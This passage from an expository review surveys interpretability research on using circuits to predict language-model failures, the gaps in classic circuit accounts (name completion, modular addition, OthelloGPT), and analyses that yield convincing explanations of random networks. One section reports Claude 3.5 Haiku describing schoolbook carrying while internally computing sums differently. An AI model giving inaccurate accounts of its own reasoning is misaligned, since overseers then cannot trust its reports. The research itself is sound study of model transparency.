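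In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each new input, they checked whether a known mechanism was at work and used the result to predict whether the model's answer was right.

The researchers tested the model on five tasks: naming the country a city is in, judging whether a price fell within a range, picking out the name that appeared only once in a sentence (a task similar to the one a well-known circuit in GPT-2 performs), answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter. They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding typing errors or replacing common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets. Accuracy fell in every case, from 98 to 71 per cent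 on one rewording of the names task.

The researchers call their check counterfactual simulation. In the cities example, they first located the activity that carries the country by copying activity from one prompt into another and seeing whether the answer changed to match. When the model answers, say, "Japan" to a new prompt, they copy the country activity from that prompt into prompts about other cities that the model had answered correctly. If the answers change to "Japan", the model probably worked out the country in its usual way, so they predict that its original answer was right. Otherwise, "Japan" probably came from somewhere else, and they predict a mistake.

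On the changed inputs, this method improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods and performed best in eight of the ten comparisons. AUC-ROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| How the researchers predicted right answers | AUC-ROC on tested inputs | AUC-ROC with a new currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |
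| A classifier trained on activity at the end of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| The model's confidence in its first words | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Anyone who compared these methods only on the tested inputs would have chosen the classifier. It also used the model's internal activity, but it had been trained to pick up whatever correlated with right answers on those inputs. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports the same weakness in tools that use internal activity to detect made-up answers. These tools did little better than chance outside their training data.

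In another experiment, Huang and colleagues began each prompt with two example cities from a single country. The model was right 89 per cent of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72 per cent with examples from Suriname. The best AUC-ROC based on the model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. It therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well when the model made more errors, which is when warnings are most useful.

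Some of the variables that Huang and colleagues found in earlier layers strongly affected the output but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when it goes on to answer incorrectly. The method also depends on knowing the mechanism. For the exam questions, which ranged from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers knew only how the model selects one of the listed options. On the tested versions of those questions, the method was slightly worse at predicting correctness than the model's own confidence.

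These results support monitoring more than blanket trust. The check needs the new input, and it gives a reason to accept or question one answer. In the sorting network example, the inspectors would wait for a list of 200 items to arrive, then check whether the swapping circuit was working properly on it. This could be very useful in a deployed system, though it requires several extra runs of the model for each answer. The inspectors could not use it to predict how often the circuit would fail.

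### Familiar sums in unfamiliar words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on additions and subtractions written in digits (44 + 22) and in words (forty-four plus twenty-two). The median model was right 87 per cent of the time with digits, but only 36 per cent with English words, 18 per cent with Spanish and 7 per cent with Italian.

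For each model, De Varda and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of units that mattered most for sums written in digits. They then measured how much those units contributed to each sum written in words. When the units contributed little, the answer was almost always wrong. A correct answer was more likely when they contributed more, but still far from certain. The researchers conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success.

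If the usual circuit is inactive on a new input, that is a strong warning, but finding it active is weaker reassurance because the model may still make a mistake elsewhere, such as misreading the number words before the circuit processes them.

In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, a simpler signal predicted correctness at least as well as the circuit did: how uncertain the model was as it began its answer. For English words, this uncertainty accounted for 11.9 per cent of the variation in correctness, compared with 11.0 per cent for the circuit. For Spanish, the figures were 20.4 and 5.3 per cent. The circuit still added some information, but uncertainty would be the better starting point for a team that only wanted to catch wrong answers.

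In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used circuits to predict how 48 image classifiers would rank by accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture. A classifier scored well if its circuit for each kind of object stayed similar across styles and distinct from its circuits for other objects. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures that compare activity instead of circuits.

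They also proved that the ranking becomes reliable as they sample more styles. The proof assumes that more accurate classifiers have higher scores, which they checked in experiments but did not prove. A buyer can use the ranking to choose between classifiers, but not to judge whether the best one is good enough.

Neither study required anyone to recognise a strategy. De Varda and colleagues measured whether the same units were involved and say they can't infer what those units compute. Banerjee and colleagues used software to compare the circuits as networks of connections. The forecasts relied on a mechanism staying the same across settings, which an unfamiliar mechanism can also do.

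### A trap for a line counter

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a mechanism to predict a specific failure. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with limited line width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, not labelled with their lengths, whereas a person can see the edge of the page.

The researchers found that the model counts the characters since the last line break, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and breaks the line if the next word won't fit. A typist might do much the same, but the model represents the counts as positions along a curve and spreads the counting over many attention heads. In one example, the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit, so the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

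Gurnee and colleagues then examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. These heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of code changes, some of them attended instead to the marker "@@", after which it can make sense to restart the count. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

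Any odd pair of characters might have disrupted the line-break prediction, so the researchers tried 180 pairs. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately and left it as the most likely continuation. The few that reduced it sharply mostly came from code, and pairs that diverted the counting heads' attention more tended to reduce it more. This makes it much more likely that the researchers had understood the failure, rather than just found an input that disrupts the model.

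But the familiar part of the account, that the model counts characters and compares the total with the width, would not have suggested that "@@" would disrupt the count, because a typist doesn't lose count there. The prediction came from examining the same heads in other text and finding that they also did something a typist wouldn't do. The correct prediction of CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple also relied on a way in which the model differs from people.

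It's unclear how widely this trap works. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found the same kind of counting in most of the modern open model families it examined, though in different layers and at different strengths. The counting was weak in the older GPT-2. T-Tech did not try the "@@" trap on any of these models. Gurnee and colleagues also left questions open even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it handles line widths that vary within a document.

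### From bracket strings to large models

The successful forecasts relied on more than recognising a method on tested inputs. Li and colleagues had hundreds of comparable networks, Huang and colleagues examined the mechanism again on each new input, and Gurnee and colleagues studied the same heads in other kinds of text. Each forecast could also have proved wrong. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) think AI research needs far more predictions of this kind. They give the example of Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found such a moth more than four decades later.

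A circuit that explains a model's successes may be little help in predicting its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits on inputs where the full model goes wrong. Most preserved much of the model's correct behaviour but did not adequately account for its errors. If a circuit gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, the cause of the mistake is probably outside the circuit.

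In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues also chose the two rules themselves, so they knew which patterns to look for and which strings would separate the networks. An auditor of a large model won't have chosen the rules, and may not know what the alternatives are or which new inputs would distinguish them. Li and colleagues add that individual heads tend to have less isolated roles in larger models, which would make any single pattern less informative.

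Huang and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues used real language models, but on narrow tasks. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. AI agents act over many steps, so small errors can compound, and the causes of a failure may be spread across many parts of the model and many points in the run. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token. An agent may produce many thousands of tokens during a job, and the decision that made the job fail may not be in any one of them.

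## Dissected circuits that left behaviour unexplained

Researchers have analysed a few narrow skills much more thoroughly than anything an AI agent does. Three of the best known are completing a sentence with the right name, adding two numbers, and choosing a legal move in the board game Othello. In each case, researchers recognised a method people could follow, but later work found behaviour that the method didn't explain.

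An account of a circuit can fall short in three ways. The network may use a different algorithm from the one people recognised, so the account is wrong. It may use the recognised algorithm along with other parts that affect its answers, so the account is right but incomplete even on the tested inputs. Or the account may hold on the tested inputs but fail on new kinds of input. Confusing these can waste effort, for example when a team adds parts to a circuit diagram whose basic idea is wrong.

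### Completing a sentence with the right name

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it nearly always favours "Mary" over "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that seemed to follow a method a person could use: find all the names, drop any that appears twice, and give the one left over. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

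They measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the scores the model gives the two names before converting them to probabilities. To test the circuit alone, they replaced all the other heads' activity with average activity from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test of whether the circuit contained every head the model uses. If it did, disabling some of its heads should damage the full model as much as it damages the circuit alone. This was roughly true for random groups of heads and for whole families of them, but a targeted search found groups for which the two results differed by as much as 87 per cent of the normal logit difference. Other parts of the model were therefore contributing even on the tested sentences, so the circuit's coverage was partial.

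Disabling all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, apparently because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues called these backup name movers and suspected that the model had learned to keep spares because its training randomly switched parts off. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They varied the strength of a signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed) and found that the contribution of many later parts changed linearly.

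Suppose a head's contribution to the right answer is 1 minus three times the strength of the signal. At the signal's normal strength of 1, the head contributes −2, so it works against the answer. If researchers remove the signal, the head contributes +1 and looks like a backup that has just switched on, though it has followed the same rule throughout. In the name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach behaved this way, working against the answer until an ablation made them look like backups.

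The more serious problem appeared when Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added "Mary was happy" to the example about the store, just before John gives away the drink, and made similar changes to other sentences. Both names now appear twice, so the three-step method drops both and has nothing left to output. Yet the researchers report that the model still chose "Mary" over "John" about 89 per cent of the time.

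That figure seems to come from the average logit difference of 2.118, which makes the right name about 8.3 times as likely as the wrong one, or 89 per cent against 11 if those were the only options. Wang and colleagues had found that the model favoured the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of similar sentences, up from 0.7 per cent of the originals. They had used their knowledge of the circuit to design those sentences, so they correctly predicted that the model would do worse. But by either measure, it did far better than a method that could not produce an answer.

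Nainani and colleagues then ran the original circuit alone on the new sentences. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "John" repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The ideal value is 1, and a value above 1 is as much a fault as one below it, because the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, including its flaws. In the last row, the full model makes "Mary" about 3.4 times as likely as "John", while the circuit makes it about 24 times as likely. Anyone who relied on the circuit would greatly overestimate the model's confidence in this answer.

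The circuit did so well because of how the researchers isolated it. They had found it on sentences in which only "John" was repeated, so its only route into the heads that detect repetition starts from the second "John". In the new sentences the second "Mary" should also reach those heads, but by a route outside the circuit, and the knockout replaces whatever passes along that route with an average. The circuit can therefore detect only the repeated "John", so it suppresses that name and outputs "Mary" almost every time. In the full model, by contrast, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names divides its attention about equally between the two names.

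Nainani and colleagues still read their results favourably. When they used the original method to find a circuit for the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads doing largely the same jobs. They had to add only 10 connections to the original 110 when "Mary" appeared twice, and 20 when it appeared three times. They also found that the model does better when the right name comes first in the sentence, and traced this partly to a head that attends more to whichever name appears first.

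This is good evidence that the parts carry over to new sentences. The three-step account of what they do together carries over less well, and was right only on the inputs it was tested on. Someone relying on the three steps would have predicted that the model couldn't answer, while someone who ran the circuit would have predicted a very confident answer. Even the enlarged circuits reproduce only 77 to 78 per cent of the model's logit difference, and the researchers left a fuller study of how the model chooses between two repeated names to future work.

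The circuit didn't always match the model even on ordinary sentences of the original kind. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the sentences on which their outputs differed most. The worst cases often involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, which an average over all sentences would hide. Their sentences included only eight possible gifts, so the results don't show how the circuit would do with others. Their test was also harsher than the original one, because the replacement activity could come from a sentence about a different place and object.

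A single faithfulness score for this circuit can also be misleading. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the score depends heavily on the ablation method, such as whether researchers disable whole heads or the connections between them.

A larger circuit can account for more of a model's behaviour, but it may become too large to understand. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in a model with standard training, 1,000 connections were enough to reach 85 per cent faithfulness on this task, while 95 per cent took 16,000. A model trained to withstand misleading inputs needed only 2,000 for 95 per cent, so the circuit size needed for high faithfulness varies from model to model.

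The circuit varies too. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) copied the activity of small sets of heads from one sentence into another with a different answer. They counted a set as sufficient if the model then gave the first sentence's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five separately trained models of the same design needed two. They also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, another small model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten models completed 91 to 99 per cent of the sentences correctly. One head was sufficient in two of the models, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining model, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

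The circuit can also change during training without a visible change in the model's accuracy. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 to the end, while the share of sentences on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. A circuit diagram made halfway through training would have been out of date by the end.

He and colleagues are more hopeful about narrow claims, such as "at most three heads are enough for this task". They registered 224 such claims in advance, audited 223 on seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220, using a test that limits the risk of accepting a false one. The usual practice of estimating from a batch of sentences is less reliable, and with 100 sentences it wrongly accepted, 38 per cent of the time, claims that were false by half a percentage point. The certificates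 apply only to sentences drawn the same way as those in the test, so they would not have revealed the problem with the second "Mary".

### Adding 36 and 59

The best example of a fully explained network is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It learned to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours, by turning numbers into rotations.

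The network places each number *n* on five circles, at an angle of 2π*kn*/113, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The higher *k* is, the further round the circle each step from one number to the next goes. The network combines the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum, using school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

The network then scores each possible answer *c* by adding up the cosines of 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113 for the five values of *k*. For 36 + 59, the right answer, 95, makes *a* + *b* − *c* zero, so all five cosines are 1 and the score is 5. For 94, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97. The real network gives the circles slightly different weights. A single circle with *k* = 1 would give 95 a score of 1 and 94 a score of 0.998, which is why the network uses several circles with larger *k*.

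Nanda and colleagues found the wave patterns that this account predicts in the network's parameters and activity, and the formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with those from the formula reduced the error on unseen sums.

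This mechanism held up in testing, but the network had only 12,769 possible inputs, each a pair of numbers to add. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on all the rest, whereas a language model has too many possible inputs to test this way.

However, the account did not describe every network that learned the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and others named the method above "the clock" and found that other training settings led to a different one, which they called "the pizza". On a circle with *k* = 1, the number 36 sits at 115 degrees and 59 at 188. The clock adds the angles to get 303 degrees, the position of 95. The pizza takes the point midway between the two positions, which lies in the direction of 151 degrees, half of 303. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the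 total from the line.

A midpoint is less useful when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. The midpoint of 36 and 59 lies 0.80 of the way from the circle's centre to its edge, but the midpoint of 0 and 56 lies only 0.01 of the way, so its direction is hard to read and the network has to rely on its other circles. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the clock has to multiply parts of the two numbers' representations together, while the pizza only adds them. Some networks contain both algorithms. Someone who had recognised the clock in one network and assumed it in the next could have been wrong about the algorithm, even though both networks give the right sums.

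McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the networks share a common mechanism. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the sets well. They found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and plainer networks with up to four layers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds a theory of why two-layer networks trained from random starting values reliably develop wave-like features.

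So clock and pizza are different algorithms when described in detail, but versions of the same algorithm when described more broadly. The broader description applies to more networks but gives less information about each of them. For instance, we can't infer from it that a network using the pizza algorithm has trouble with the pair 0 and 56.

A similar disagreement arose over a harder task called group multiplication, here combining two shuffles of a few cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. Chughtai and others argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks extend the rotation method by representing each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplying the matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and others then examined networks trained under identical conditions and found that they instead sorted shuffles into families, called cosets,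 and used these to find the answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested such accounts by trying to turn them into proofs that a network reaches a certain accuracy. The two earlier accounts alone gave no useful guarantee. A more complete account that brought the two closer together guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on shuffles of five items. A description that seems to explain a network but can't support even a weak guarantee has probably left out something important.

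Large language models also learn to add. At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing 5, carrying 1 and adding the tens. When asked how it had reached 95, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku described this method. Lindsey and others (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the model's internal computation and found that it had used a different one. One path roughly estimated the total, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the total must end in 5. If the estimate is somewhere from 88 to 97, the total must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

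Anyone who believed the model's description would therefore have had the wrong algorithm. Lindsey and others suggest that the model learned to explain sums from text written by people but had to find its own way of doing them. The mistake would also affect forecasts of how the model handles longer numbers. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is accurate to within about ten. For six-digit numbers, the model would need a much better estimate or some further mechanism. At least part of the mechanism did work in more than one setting, however. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like a sum, such as a citation where the year followed from the journal's volume number.

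Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four open models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb, rather than with carrying or any other single procedure. For example, when Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron that is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they raise it enough for the model to output it.

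About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of each layer, were enough for correct arithmetic. The researchers could match 91 per cent of them to a rule of thumb. They then disabled all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other sums. It didn't fall to zero, partly because each sum relies on several unrelated rules.

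These rules also partly explained the model's mistakes. On sums it got wrong, the rules that applied raised the right answer's score too weakly, although more rules applied to those sums than to the ones it got right. Nikankin and colleagues note that they chose the types of rule themselves and may have imposed human categories on the model. The models they studied also read a number like 226 as a single token, whereas carrying requires separate digits, so models that read digit by digit might work differently.

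Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that a more orderly method, a version of the clock, lies behind the rules. Their evidence includes two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a neuron that follows a wave will also look like a rule about remainders. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves play a role but consider them only part of the mechanism. If they are right, the clock is a correct account of only part of how the models add. The dispute matters for forecasts because a bag of rules can have gaps where a clock would not.

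New kinds of input cause a separate problem, whichever account is right. When de Varda and colleagues wrote sums in words instead of digits, the models' accuracy dropped sharply and their circuits changed. On average, the digit and English-word circuits shared only 14.5 per cent of their combined units, and the figures for Spanish and Italian were about half that. Models whose English circuits overlapped more with their digit circuits were more accurate in English. So even if we fully understood how a model adds 36 and 59, we might understand little about how it adds the same numbers written as words.

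### A board inside a network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs then become the player's. A single move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

Kenneth Li and others, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a version of GPT-2 only on lists of Othello moves. It was never given the board or the rules, but it learned to choose legal moves. They suspected that it was keeping track of the board, as a person would, so they trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recount that the probes misclassified 1.7 per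 cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent for an untrained network.

A probe can pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the internal board. The network's moves then changed to suit the altered board, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. Nanda and others later showed, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that the board was easier to read if they labelled occupied squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They could then change the network's moves with simple arithmetic on its internal activity.

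*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a strong case for an internal model of the game. It asks readers to imagine hearing legal Othello moves called out as they play, then finding two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches their board. They would naturally conclude that the caller uses the seeds to keep track of the game. The intervention adds further evidence, like moving a seed and hearing the next call change.

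The existence of the board does not explain how the network updates it or uses it to find a legal move. In the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two others found many narrow rules instead of one general procedure. One rule was that square B4 is empty if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves, whereas a person would just check whether anyone had played B4. The rule is correct when a player takes A4, but a player could take B4 later, so the network needs other rules to correct the result.

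OthelloGPT can both represent the board and use narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to find neurons that follow rules about the board. It still describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. On this view, the original account is right but incomplete, because it identifies what the network represents without explaining how the network computes that representation. Nanda and others had already seen hints of separate circuits for choosing moves near the end of the game.

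A model's reliance on narrow rules matters less if the rules cover every case. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, whereas no heuristic is likely to cover all possible sums. In Othello, for example, a line of trapped discs can run from a corner square in three directions and be one to six discs long, so only 18 patterns make a corner move legal. A network that learned all 18 separately would be as reliable on corner moves as one that had learned the general rule.

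*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the internal boards were consistent. A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after two games that reach the same position by different moves, and it should distinguish games that reach different positions. An Othello network trained on artificially generated games did very well on these tests. One trained on championship games did badly, even though it almost always chose legal moves. Champions avoid many positions that random play produces, so the network had fewer examples from which to learn what the rules imply there.

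In the same research, a network trained on taxi routes in New York gave nearly perfect directions, but its accuracy fell to 67 per cent when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets. Someone who had seen it give directions only on open streets could easily have concluded that it had an accurate map of the city.

Yuan and Søgaard defend the idea of an internal board with evidence from seven older and newer language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models' internal representations of the same games matched closely, sometimes with up to 99 per cent similarity. This makes it less likely that the board was an artefact of the probes or of one particular network, but it doesn't show how each model uses the board. Results were less encouraging in their test of planning, which asked the models for two moves in a row instead of one.

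| Training games for GPT-2 | Illegal moves, one at a time | Errors when asked for two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially generated | Under 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Championship | 5.6% | 28.1% |

If each of the championship network's two moves had independently carried a 5.6 per cent chance of error, the network would have failed about 11 per cent of the time. The network chose the first move itself, so the position before the second may be unlike those in its training games. This network's internal board seems to be another mechanism that is right only on tested inputs.

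In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave Othello networks a little extra training on new tasks about the board, to see which positions the networks would treat as similar. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. This makes sense for a network originally trained only to choose the next move, but it could mislead anyone who hoped to use its internal representation of the board for something else, such as judging who is winning.

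### Circuits that survived harder tests

The worst-case search that revealed faults in the name-completion circuit found no comparable fault in another circuit from GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 32. Even in the ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, the circuit and the full model gave the same most likely continuation. The remaining differences were predictable. They were largest when the sentence had a late year such as 94, which leaves few possible answers, and the replacement activity came from a sentence with an early year, which leaves nearly all of them open.

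*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes another circuit that did well, this one for agreement between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The circuit worked for subjects and verbs that the researchers had held back. On most altered versions of the sentences it reproduced 81 to 88 per cent of the behaviour, compared with 83 per cent on the originals. The exception was sentences with an adverb just before the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet probably are". The researchers could report this limit along with the finding because they had looked for sentences on which the circuit might fail.

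A model can use different circuits for agreement depending on the sentence pattern. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that in GPT-2 small, sentence patterns for the same agreement task fell into two groups. Circuits within a group had much in common, but circuits from different groups barely overlapped. Someone who dissected the model using only one group of patterns would have found a real agreement circuit and learned almost nothing about the parts the model uses for the other group.

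## Convincing explanations produced by the method

Later work found gaps in the accounts of name completion, addition and Othello, but each account described something the network had learned. An analysis can also produce a recognisable explanation of a network that has learned nothing, or an explanation that fits a model's answers but describes steps the model doesn't take.

### A salmon in a brain scanner

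In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests. If nothing is happening in 10,000 volumes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by accident, about 500 will pass.

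Méloux and colleagues begin *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* with this story. They use "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. In their simplest example, they gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an older Google language model, with random parameters. They found patterns in its activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations.

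A correction doesn't help with their next example. They trained probes, the small classifiers used to find the Othello board, to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from the activity of trained BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than the same kind of probe trained on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that trained BERT works out whether a review is positive. Even a random network responds differently to "awful" and "wonderful", and a probe can learn to classify sentiment from that difference.

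The test's p-value is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network, plus one, divided by the total number of copies plus one. If seven of 100 copies do as well, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is too high to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to pass if none of them does as well, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

Some findings hold up when trained layers are compared with random ones. In the small model Pythia-160m, probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors that represent words before the first layer accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the vectors after random layers accounted for about 38 per cent. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than probes on the random layers. So the model had learned some geography in its layers,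 but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

### Heat maps of a ruined network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran an earlier version of this test on heat maps. They replaced an image model's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the maps at each stage. If a map shows what the model has learned, it should change as the learned parameters are replaced.

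Maps from two of the methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. A third group, including the popular method integrated gradients, gave a mixed result. The researchers could still make out a bird in these maps after randomising several blocks of layers. But the maps also show whether each part of the picture counted for or against the answer, and this information stopped matching the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the ruined network's map as an explanation.

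In a second test, the researchers trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. For one of these networks, Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and the two looked very similar. People expect a competent model to look at the outline of a bird, so a map that traces the outline seems to show good reasoning, regardless of what the model computed.

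### Readable features from random parameters

Sparse autoencoders can produce the same kind of false reassurance. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. For each autoencoder, they had a language model describe 100 features from the texts that activated them most. They then tested whether a language model could use each description to tell words that activated the feature from words that didn't.

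In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They were further apart in the smallest models. Another version gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so nothing about the word stayed the same. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that a network can fail the test. A network with fixed random parameters passes because it treats each word consistently.

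One feature from a random network responded to the word "Christian". Two of its top three examples were about Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, and the third was about Christian leaders. The automatic description mentioned nouns related to "religion or technology". An auditor could take that description as evidence that the model had formed a concept, although the feature only detected a word.

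The trained models differed from the random networks in their later layers, where features tended to respond to a wider variety of words and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, most features continued to respond to one word or a few. The usual score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, and they cite chess research in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language may be a special case, because a rare word often carries a rare concept on its own.

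Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the directions that represent features at random values, and in another they did the same to the patterns that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a third, they let the directions move up to about 37 degrees from a random start, which still leaves room to learn something. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

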